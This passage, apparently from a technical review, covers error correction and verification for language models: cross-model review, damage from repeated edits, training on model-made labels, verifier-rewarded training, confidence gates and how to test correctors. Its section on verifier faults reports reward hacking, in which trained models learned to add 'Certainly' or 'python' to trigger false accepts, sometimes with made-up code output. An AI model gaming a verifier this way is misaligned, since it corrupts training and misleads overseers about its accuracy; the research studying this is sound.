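Song tested how many more errors two reviews find when a different model does one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.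 Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against the original outputs, so the comparison is provisional.

In the catalogue study by Scarinci and colleagues, three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. So varying the model family helped more than varying the prompt, but only by about two points.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the nine judges'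 effective number of votes to about 3.5, but Kohli did not find a set of models that achieved this.

Choosing judges by their measured errors may work better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. It also raised another measure of effective size, based on how the judges' labels depart from the spread of human opinion, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge with different errors was more useful than a strong one that repeated the panel's mistakes. Li and colleagues chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the gains, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

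Mixing generators has a similar limit. Iyengar calculated that combining answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH would add 5 points if the two models failed independently. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because the models mostly failed on the same problems.

#### Other representations

A model may also make different mistakes when it expresses the same answer in another form. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do so that software can check the program. A language model writes the specification from a description in ordinary language, which it may misunderstand.

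A vote among repeated attempts can select a common misunderstanding. In one task, the program had to find the last place where a list decreases, or return −1 if there was none. Of 30 attempts at a specification, 8 wrongly always allowed −1 and only 5 were right, so the vote selected the wrong version.

Dai and colleagues instead built two small formal languages for each task, using pieces of the model's earlier attempts. Both languages could express the same specifications, but their structures differed too much for the model to translate between them by swapping symbols. The model wrote the specification separately in each language, and the system accepted it only if a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) proved the two versions equivalent.

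When two attempts were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way less often if they were in different languages than if they were in the same one. The rate fell from 25.2% within a language to 21.9% across the two languages on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench. The next table compares the method with a vote, with results averaged over three model settings. A specification counts as correct if it passed every test of valid behaviour and rejected every faulty program.

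| | HumanEval+, vote | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, vote | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that were correct | 52% | 60% | 43% | 57% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 73% | 30% | 49% | 9% |

The higher accuracy came with far fewer accepted answers. Some of that loss was desirable, because the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The vote still accepted an answer for many tasks where none of the candidates was correct. Errors in the two languages also still overlap heavily, because both versions came from the same attempts and rewriting an attempt in another notation does not remove its misunderstandings.

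#### Evidence from outside the answer

A verifier can share all of the generator's habits and still catch its errors if it examines something the generator did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways this can happen with a single model. Comparing several attempts shows where they disagree, and the verifier can then look up a source or repeat a calculation for that specific claim. The generator had the same tools, but a single attempt doesn't show where they are needed.

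The verifiers in the medical-image study could see the image but mostly repeated the original misreading, which shows that access to the evidence is not enough to catch a misreading. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model run a narrower test, MirageCheck, on each answer it had accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about a detail in the image that would distinguish them, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either answer. A final step decides which answer the observation supports, and the acceptance stands only if it supports the original.

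The table gives averages over six models and five datasets. In the strongest earlier method that Jin and colleagues tested, the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Right answers accepted (β) | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-verification | 73% | 84% | 1.15 |
| Findings described first | 59% | 74% | 1.26 |
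| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% | 1.57 |

Acceptance by an ordinary verifier was almost no evidence that an answer was right, since it multiplied the odds by only 1.15. MirageCheck made acceptance more informative but also rejected many more right answers. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the paper's summary reports a 14.6-point drop in false accepts from the strongest earlier method, while its results table implies a 19.4-point drop.

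Evidence that does not depend on the model's own judgement had larger effects in two cases described earlier. A citation checker made few mistakes of either kind when a conventional program looked up each reference first, and Gemini damaged far fewer of its own correct transcripts when it had the recording. This evidence could contradict what the model expected, which a second opinion from a similar model rarely does.

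## Repeated editing and correction fed back into training

A corrector's mistake can do more harm when its output is used again. If other models edit the same document, each works from the version it receives and may treat an earlier wrong word as part of the original. If the output is used as training data, or a verifier's verdict as a training reward, the mistake can change how the trained model handles every similar case.

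### Twenty edits to one document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up in a document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, sheet music and Python programming.

Each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files in date order. A model that made no mistakes would recover the original, so the researchers don't need a reference answer for each stage. Every instruction goes to a fresh session, and the model isn't told that it is undoing an earlier edit. A program then extracts the content, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and scores its similarity to the original from 0 to 100.

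The table shows average scores after one, five and ten of these round trips, or 2, 10 and 20 edits. The last column shows what the score after 20 edits would have been if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | 20 edits at constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
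| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

On average, the three strongest models lost 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 lost 50%. The models dated from spring 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, and Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the scale if that continued.

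DELEGATE-52 tests general editing, not correction. Splitting and merging a ledger moves far more text than fixing its typing errors would, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of the harm from correcting a document 20 times. But in a chain of correctors, as in the test, later models receive only the current version and usually can't restore what an earlier one lost.

Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the loss to a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice.

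Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models completing the tasks with almost no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on structured and repetitive documents. The researchers link the result to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their work during training.

Laban and colleagues tested four OpenAI models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about six points lower on average than they did without the tools, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Laban told VentureBeat that this happens because models can't yet write reliable programs for so many file formats, so they rewrite whole files instead. More specialised tools, such as one that moves entries within a ledger, might avoid this.

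Microsoft adds in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the tool set was simplified and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps. It gives no figures for such systems.

### Why the loss slows down

Gemini's loss was nearly constant at first. After 12 edits it scored 83.9, close to the 82 expected from constant loss. It then lost only three points over the last eight edits, compared with about ten if the loss had stayed constant.

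Repeated tasks may account for some of this. Each document had between five and ten pairs of edits, and most had fewer than ten, so the later round trips reused earlier pairs. An edit that has already dropped a document's footnotes can't drop them again. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because the repeats began no earlier than the sixth round trip.

Differences between documents would also slow the average loss. Suppose that 80 of 100 documents never lose anything and the other 20 lose 16% of what remains in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 3.2%, as it was for Gemini. After ten, the average score is 83.5, rather than the 72 it would be if every document lost 3.2% each time, because the vulnerable documents have less left to lose after each round trip. Gemini's results suggest some variation of this kind. The first round trip lowered the score by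 at least ten points in 6.5% of its runs. If every round trip carried that same risk, 51% of runs would have avoided such a loss over ten round trips, but 62% did.

A third possibility is that the text settles into a form the model tends not to change. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found this when a model repeatedly refined scientific abstracts. A Gemini judge preferred the final versions to the originals and gave them perfect marks for technical accuracy, though the judge may share the reviser's preferences. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly processed text may either fall into a cycle or keep diverging, so settling is not guaranteed.

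None of these explanations means that the model becomes more careful. A new kind of edit or a fresh document could bring back the original rate of loss. The damage continued in longer runs, where GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100. Unlike in the two-state model of repeated correction, few repairs offset the damage.

Edits in the same direction are more likely to add up than edits that vary. In the essay study described earlier, Abdulhai and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to compare the meaning of drafts and revisions. The students' revisions made small changes in various directions, while the models' revisions made larger changes in a common direction and moved the essays into a region that contained no human-written essays. Whether errors are consistent or varied also matters when models learn from corrected text.

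### Training on model-made labels

Developers often have one model label or correct training data for another. The first model, the teacher, might transcribe recordings, and a corrector might then edit the transcripts. Training then adjusts the parameters of the second model, the learner, to make those transcripts more probable given the recordings.

Suppose 1,000 recordings contain the drug name "Cerebyx" and the teacher gets 600 of them wrong. If its mistakes are random and spread across dozens of misspellings, "Cerebyx" is still the most common label and the learner can learn it. But if the teacher writes "Celebrex" all 600 times, the learner will assign a higher probability to "Celebrex". A learner that always writes the most probable word could then get the name wrong every time, compared with 60% of the time for the teacher.

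*Pseudo2Real* (2025) describes this problem in speech recognition. Models trained on a teacher's transcripts inherit its consistent errors, such as missing rare words or misreading an accent. The proposed remedy relies on that consistency. Where human transcripts existed, the researchers trained one copy of a recogniser on them and another on the teacher's transcripts. The difference between their parameters represents the effect of the teacher's errors. Adding that difference to a recogniser trained only on a teacher's transcripts improved its accuracy on new accents.

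A language model can correct a speech recogniser's transcripts before they are used for training, but this doesn't always help. *Semi-supervised Learning for Code-Switching ASR with Large Language Model Filter* (2024) examined this in speech that mixes Mandarin and English. The language model improved the transcripts overall, but training directly on its versions still caused problems. It correctly changed "blas" to "blasts" in a sentence that was otherwise right. But where the recogniser had garbled most of a Chinese title, the language model replaced it with a common good-luck phrase that was further from what the speaker had said. The researchers therefore trained only on transcripts that the language model had barely changed. This filter removes many bad labels, but it may also remove the unusual speech that would be most useful for training.

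Correction worked better when the language model had more evidence. In *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025), a language model combined and corrected transcripts from several recognisers. A new recogniser trained on the corrected transcripts did better than one trained on uncorrected transcripts from an ensemble of the same recognisers. Disagreements between the recognisers may have helped the language model in the same way as a list of candidate transcripts. One recogniser had already been trained on part of the same speech, which may have made its transcripts unusually accurate.

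*ReHear* (2026) gives the corrector the recording as well as the transcript. The recogniser transcribes new speech, a language model that accepts audio corrects the transcripts, and the recogniser trains on the corrected versions before the cycle repeats. Each round of correction can therefore draw on the recording, which earlier mistakes have not altered. After training, the recogniser runs without the language model.

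### Using a verifier's verdict as a reward

Training can also use verdicts instead of corrected text. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the generator writes several answers to each question, often eight, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely, and those below it less likely.

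If the verifier's errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of β, the true-accept rate, and a wrong one earns α, the false-accept rate. Subtracting the group average leaves the difference between them:

strength of the training signal = β − α

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out how the relative sizes of α and β affect training. When β is larger, right answers become more common, and errors mainly slow this down. When the two are equal, training favors neither right nor wrong answers overall. When α is larger, wrong answers take over.

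A verifier can therefore be useful for training even if it is poor at selecting answers. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 32%, α was 0.1 and β was 0.9. The difference between them is 0.8, so training with random errors of this size should still favour right answers.

Experiments support the direction of this result more than they support full recovery. Gupta and Joshi report that a test on programming problems with a difference of 0.3 ended at a score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, only four points below its result with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although β was still well above α.

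### Shared errors within a group

GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer with the average of its group. This should reduce the effect of any one faulty verdict, but it works less well if the verifier makes the same mistake on several answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths questions, all written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within a group. By the formula for effective votes, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

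The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in unit notation, but 0.69 for answers containing square roots. A rule-based verifier that can't parse a particular form of expression will reject it every time. However, Xin notes that some of the correlation may arise only because some questions are harder than others.

A high correlation doesn't necessarily make training worse. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts all eight, the rewards are equal, so comparing them provides no training signal. If the verifier accepts only one, training reinforces that wrong answer. This may be why errors that affect whole groups have done less harm in experiments than scattered ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less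 than 2.

### Errors that the generator can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. Because the right answers were known, they could introduce specific faults into the verifier and track the models' true accuracy.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Usually slower improvement |
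| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses |

False rejections did limited harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, for example, Qwen switched to Chinese.

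Models learned to trigger the false accepts instead. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and usually continued with sound arithmetic. It then earned the full reward whether or not the result was right, so the reward could no longer improve its accuracy. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an error-free verifier.

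The two words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Egashira and colleagues scored each trigger by how much better or worse answers containing it did than the rest of their group, as judged by an error-free verifier. Common triggers with a negative score led to collapse, while those with a positive score led to an early plateau. Rare triggers with a negative score tended to disappear before they could do harm.

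The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. They then had it accept only those on one side, which reduced false accepts at the start. Training went worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

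These faults were artificial, but language-model judges have similar ones. Some accept a stock opening phrase in place of an answer, as described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run with such a judge, 94% of the generator's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### When an imperfect verifier still improves the learner

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a generator trained on programming problems with a language model as its verifier reached a peak reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when trained with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi attribute that result to a verifier with 30 billion parameters and report that training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached only 0.704. Verifier quality made the difference here, although each figure comes from a single run. The paper does not claim that training can withstand persistent biases.

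A weak second check can also help if it covers only the kind of decision the first check often gets wrong. Rule-based maths verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unfamiliar format. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. A small language model rechecked only the rejected answers, so it could not overturn correct acceptances. Adding this check raised the trained generator's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%.

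Rewards can be mostly right even when the labels behind them are mostly wrong. One method that Gupta and Joshi review treats the generator's most common answer to each question as the correct label and rewards answers that match it. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if the most common answer is 12 and the others are 9, 15 and 31, all of them wrong, the last three still correctly receive no reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition problems when trained this way.

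The advantage faded in longer training on larger sets of questions. As the generator's answers became more alike, more of them matched the wrong majority. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Outside checks prevented much of this damage. When a proof checker had to confirm the majority answer, generators did about as well as they did with known answers, averaging 35.40 compared with 35.56 in one comparison.

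Gains on a few models can overstate how much models learn from a noisy reward. Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model.

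The rewards seen during training don't reveal when a verifier has accepted a wrong answer, because that answer gets the same reward as a right one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information from ordinary training is generally not enough to detect these errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing right answers. They add a correction based on audits, which independently check some of the answers. In their experiments, auditing only part of the output reduced accepted errors and increased right answers. Their guarantee for this correction holds only if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward for wrong answers.

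Egashira and colleagues found that how much checking is needed depends on the fault. Using an error-free verifier at one training step in ten was enough to undo most of an early plateau. Preventing the collapse required using it at half the steps, and even then the model usually kept the trigger in its answers, alongside correct working.

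## Deciding where to correct and testing the net effect

A system doesn't have to correct every output or none. It can decide case by case. Let q be the chance that a particular output is already right. Correction then has a chance (1 − q)r of repairing it and a chance q·d of damaging it, so it is worthwhile on average when

(1 − q)r > q·d

which is the same as q < r/(r + d). With r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.857. An output that is 70% likely to be right should go to the corrector, and one that is 95% likely to be right should not.

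The rule gives equal weight to repairing an output and damaging one. If damage matters λ times as much, the cut-off becomes r/(r + λd). With λ = 4, it drops from 0.857 to 0.60, so the system corrects only outputs that are quite likely to be wrong. Zhang also gives a version that subtracts a penalty for the extra computation, but the experiments weight repairs and damage equally and apply no such penalty.

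Both rates have to come from outputs similar to the one in question. A corrector that rarely damages ordinary sentences may damage 40% of rare words, as in the earlier invented transcript. Using the overall rate would then lead to the wrong decision for an unusual name.

### Confidence scores as estimates of q

Many models can attach a confidence score to an output. A speech recogniser can derive one from the probabilities it assigns to competing words, and a chat model can include a percentage in its answer. The score can serve as q if it is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

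Suppose an overconfident generator assigns a confidence of 0.95 to outputs that are right only 80% of the time. With the cut-off at 0.857, the system does not correct them, although correction would have raised their accuracy by two points. If an underconfident generator instead assigns 0.80 to outputs that are right 95% of the time, the system corrects them and lowers their accuracy by about three points.

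Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, the gap was 0.139 for the models' stated confidence and 0.093 for a score based on how many of an answer's claims passed a database check. Rescaling that score using answers already known to be right or wrong reduced the gap to 0.060.

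Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 0.75 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, work out how much separation a *gate* needs. A gate is a rule that sends only some outputs to the corrector, such as those with confidence below a threshold. If r and d are the rates among the outputs it sends, the gate raises accuracy when

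share of wrong outputs sent ÷ share of right outputs sent > p·d ÷ ((1 − p)r)

For the generator that is right on 1,900 of 2,000 answers, correcting everything repaired 30 answers and damaged 95, so the right-hand side is 3.2. A gate that sends 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones to the corrector falls just short of this, with 18 answers repaired and 19 damaged. If the gate sends only 10% of the right ones, damage falls to 9 or 10 answers and correction reduces the total number of errors.

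Few of the models that Chen and colleagues tested met this condition with a useful margin. The smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, made many errors, but their confidence did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones well enough. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had better signals but hardly ever changed a wrong answer to a right one. Of 29 combinations of model and task, only one was even marginally suitable for a gate, and its gain on held-out questions was negligible.

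A low score also doesn't mean the corrector can fix the output. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence did not predict which of its revisions would succeed, either on trivia questions or when it judged whether one sentence implied another. When the sentences neither implied nor contradicted each other, the model was more confident in the wrong answers it endorsed than in the right ones.

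With enough labelled outputs, a team doesn't need to treat the score as a probability. It can group the outputs by score, run the corrector, and count how many outputs in each group are repaired and how many are damaged. Dividing these counts by the group's size estimates (1 − q)r and q·d directly.

### What selective correction has achieved

Zhang trained gates that used only the first answer and the signals that came with it, then compared them with always keeping the first answer and with always revising it.

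| Model and questions | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate clearly helped in the first case. In the second, nearly all of the gain came from revision, but it would have appeared to come from the gate if the results had been compared only with the first answers. In the third, the gate prevented a gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang also picked whichever of the three policies appeared best for each of 82 combinations of model and test, and in 10 of them the chosen policy still scored below the first answers. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm that every gate was designed without using the test questions.

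The simplest way to decide whether to correct an answer is to ask the model whether it is right. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tried this, sampling the model's judgment nine times in each round. Repeated correction usually broke more answers than it fixed, whether the system required one objection, a majority or all nine before revising.

Liu and Meng had more success with their instruction to verify before revising, which stopped GPT-4o-mini from making harmful revisions. It made almost no difference to models that already made few harmful revisions, as one would expect if it works by preventing them. Another method they tried, which relied on the model's confidence, also stopped harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

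#### Confidence in disordered speech

Speech recognition offers a better source of confidence scores because they come from a system that has processed the recording. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to correct transcripts of speech by people with Parkinson's disease. In one version, the model received a score after each word, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", where the correct transcript is "how many refills". In another, the model received no scores and was given only transcripts that contained a low-scoring word.

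The table gives word error rates. TORGO is a separate collection of recordings from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy.

| Method | Parkinson's, shared texts | Parkinson's, other speech | TORGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.64% | 9.94% | 10.83% |
| Correct every transcript, no scores | 4.69% | 10.56% | 20.01% |
| Correct only if a word scores low | 4.55% | 9.87% | 10.73% |
| Correct with scores in the prompt | 4.95% | 9.48% | 10.58% |

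Correcting everything without confidence scores nearly doubled the error rate on TORGO. In one sentence, the recogniser correctly wrote "teased" with a confidence of 0.99, and the corrector changed it to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times. When given the confidence score, the corrector left the word unchanged.

Confidence scores prevented most of this harm but added few repairs. The paper's headline 47% reduction in errors on TORGO is relative to the corrector without scores; relative to no correction, the reduction is 2.3%. The large gains in the first column are also a poor guide to performance on new speech, because many participants read the same texts and the corrector had probably seen them in training.

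Even the small gains depended on the settings. Hernandez and colleagues tried 12 ways of calculating the scores. On TORGO transcripts from a second recogniser, Whisper, the error rates ranged from 8.51% to 15.40%, and only one was below the uncorrected transcripts' 8.64%.

The scores were useful for ranking but would have been poor values of q. On TORGO they averaged 0.954 among the less confident utterances and 0.989 among the rest. Those averages would suggest that at most 5% of words were wrong, but the actual error rate was nearly 11%.

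#### Conservative training data

A corrector can also learn when to leave text alone. Its training examples usually pair a recogniser's output with a reference transcript, and it can learn wrong corrections from some of these pairs. *Robust ASR Error Correction with Conservative Data Filtering* (Udagawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives a Japanese example in which the recogniser wrote the equivalent of "in case of one-to-one" and the reference had "in case one-to-one". A corrector trained on that pair learns to remove a word that belongs there.

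Udagawa and colleagues trained a corrector on pairs of recogniser text and reference text, and kept a correction only if it passed two tests. A language model had to assign the reference at least as high a probability as the recogniser's text, and a second model had to do the same given only the sounds the recogniser had detected. When a pair failed, they replaced the reference with the recogniser's text, which trained the corrector to make no change. This worked better than discarding the pair. Of the pairs in which the two texts differed, 42% failed.

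They tested the correctors on 21 sets of Japanese speech from subjects outside the training data.

| | Average character error rate | Transcripts changed | Test sets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.84% | n/a | n/a |
| Trained on all pairs | 12.51% | 43.0% | 8 of 21 |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 11.69% | 13.9% | 15 of 21 |

The filtered corrector did better mainly by making fewer changes. The first test probably makes the corrector worse on unusual content, though the study doesn't measure this. When a speaker uses a rare word and the recogniser writes a common one, the reference will often be the less probable text, so the corrector learns to leave the mistake in place.

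### Running the test

Testing a corrector starts with specifying its model, instructions, settings and the information it receives. Reitich treats a change in any of these as a new operation that needs its own measurement. The test then has to score the same items before and after correction, because two separate samples can't show which outputs changed.

The scoring rule has to stay the same too, and it has to measure the final output both with and without correction. A verifier's verdict can't be the second score. If the first score records whether an answer is right and the second records whether the verifier accepts it, the differences between them are the verifier's mistakes, not answers that correction fixed or broke.

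A rule that is the same on paper can still treat the two outputs differently. Scoring programs usually count an answer as wrong if they can't find it in the text. If the first response runs out of space before it states a result, and the second pass merely states it, the scorer records a repair. Chen and colleagues separate such cases with the identity

change in accuracy = change where both answers are readable + right answers that become readable − right answers that become unreadable

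In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, readability had a larger effect than changes between readable answers. Changing the prompts could turn revision's apparent harm into an apparent gain. To test the cause, reasoning that models had already written was forced to end in a readable answer. This removed a median of 71% of the discrepancy between the total effect and the effect on readable answers. In five tests of two much larger models, revision appeared to add as much as 27.5 points with no net change among the readable answers.

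This may explain the 17% first-pass score of Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang's GSM8K test. The same problem arose in *Grounded verification*, where correction seemed to raise accuracy on physical constants from 84% to 99%. Nearly all of the gain came from a program that misread numbers. After the researchers fixed it, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

The results should separately count the wrong outputs the corrector fixed and the right outputs it broke, alongside how many outputs were right and wrong to begin with. A fair evaluation also compares the corrector with a baseline that uses the same extra computation to generate more answers to vote on or choose from. Kamoi and colleagues found that unfair evaluations had led earlier research to overrate self-correction.

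*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) shows how much a method's net gain can depend on the baseline. Its method monitors a model's internal activity during an answer and backs up when it detects a likely error. On 500 maths problems, it solved 80 that the ordinary model missed and missed 4 that the ordinary model solved, a net gain of 76. Compared with choosing the best of 16 sampled answers, it gained 74 problems and lost 35. That net gain of 39 is about half as large, although the 16 samples may well have used more computation.

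In *Grounded verification*, choosing the best of eight answers took about 8 times the original number of model calls, while correcting flagged claims took about 1.75 times. Choosing the best of eight gave a lower error rate (21%, against 24% for correction) on the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, a property that models have partly learned. Correction did better on rare molecular formulas, which the models had often never learned. On the energy task, correction came within three percentage points using less than a quarter of the calls, which a comparison of error rates alone would not show.

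A team should not use the known answers to decide which outputs to revise or when to stop, as happened in GPT-4's run with labels. It also should not use the final test items to choose the prompt, threshold or number of rounds. It can make those choices on one set of labelled items and then run the finished system once on another. Picking the best of 12 confidence settings on the disordered-speech test recordings made a method that usually worsened Whisper's transcripts appear to improve them.

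### How much the counts can show

When Llama solved problems with Mistral's worked solutions in view, it made 32 repairs and damaged 114 answers. The other 354 answers stayed right or stayed wrong, so they say nothing about the direction of the effect. If correction were neutral, each of the 146 changes would be as likely to be a repair as damage, and one would expect about 73 of each. *McNemar's test* measures how far the counts depart from that:

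(repairs − damage)² ÷ (repairs + damage) = 82² ÷ 146 = 46

A neutral corrector would produce a test statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and one of 46 less than once in a billion tests. The estimated loss is 16.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The one-point gain on 2,000 questions discussed earlier gives a value of 20 if the corrector repaired 20 answers and damaged none, which is strong evidence of a benefit. If it repaired 300 and damaged 280, the value is only 0.7, and a neutral corrector could easily have produced the same gain.

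For small counts, it is better to calculate the exact probability, treating each fixed or broken answer as a fair coin toss. When *Grounded verification* extended its checks to the final answers of 52 tasks across four models, correction fixed 19 answers and broke 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 0.66% of the time.

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. Words in the same recording are not independent, because a single bad passage can damage dozens of them, and repeated runs of the same question are not independent either. In these cases, the analysis should treat each recording or question as the unit.

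If a corrector damages none of the 300 correct outputs in a test, its true damage rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, finding zero cases in n items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n.

If a generator is right 95% of the time, a corrector that damages 1% of the right outputs must repair 19% of the wrong ones to break even. A test with 300 right outputs would include only about 16 wrong ones. If the corrector repaired four of those, its true repair rate could be anywhere from 7% to 52%, so the test would not show whether correction helps. Showing that the damage rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 right outputs, with none damaged. Rare names need their own sample, because even if the corrector damages none of 60, its damage rate on them could still be about 5%.

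### Test text the corrector has already seen

A corrector is at high risk of restoring test sentences from memory when a language has little text online, because training data and public tests tend to draw on the same few sources. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, published in May 2026, examined this risk in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands.

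The researchers used two test sets. The public one had 3,171 recordings from Common Voice, whose sentences come mostly from Wikipedia. For the other, they took 103 sentences from a storybook they couldn't find in electronic form, and a native speaker wrote 100 more. Four men read these sentences aloud, making 811 recordings.

A recogniser trained on 5.5 hours of Frisian produced five candidate transcripts of each recording. The language models received all five and wrote a corrected version, from prompts containing zero to ten worked examples. The table gives word error rates, using each language model's best result. The trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, and the oracle always picks the best of the five candidates.

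| Method | Public set | Unpublished set |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with trigram model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Frisian | 13.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Oracle | 9.6% | 18.0% |

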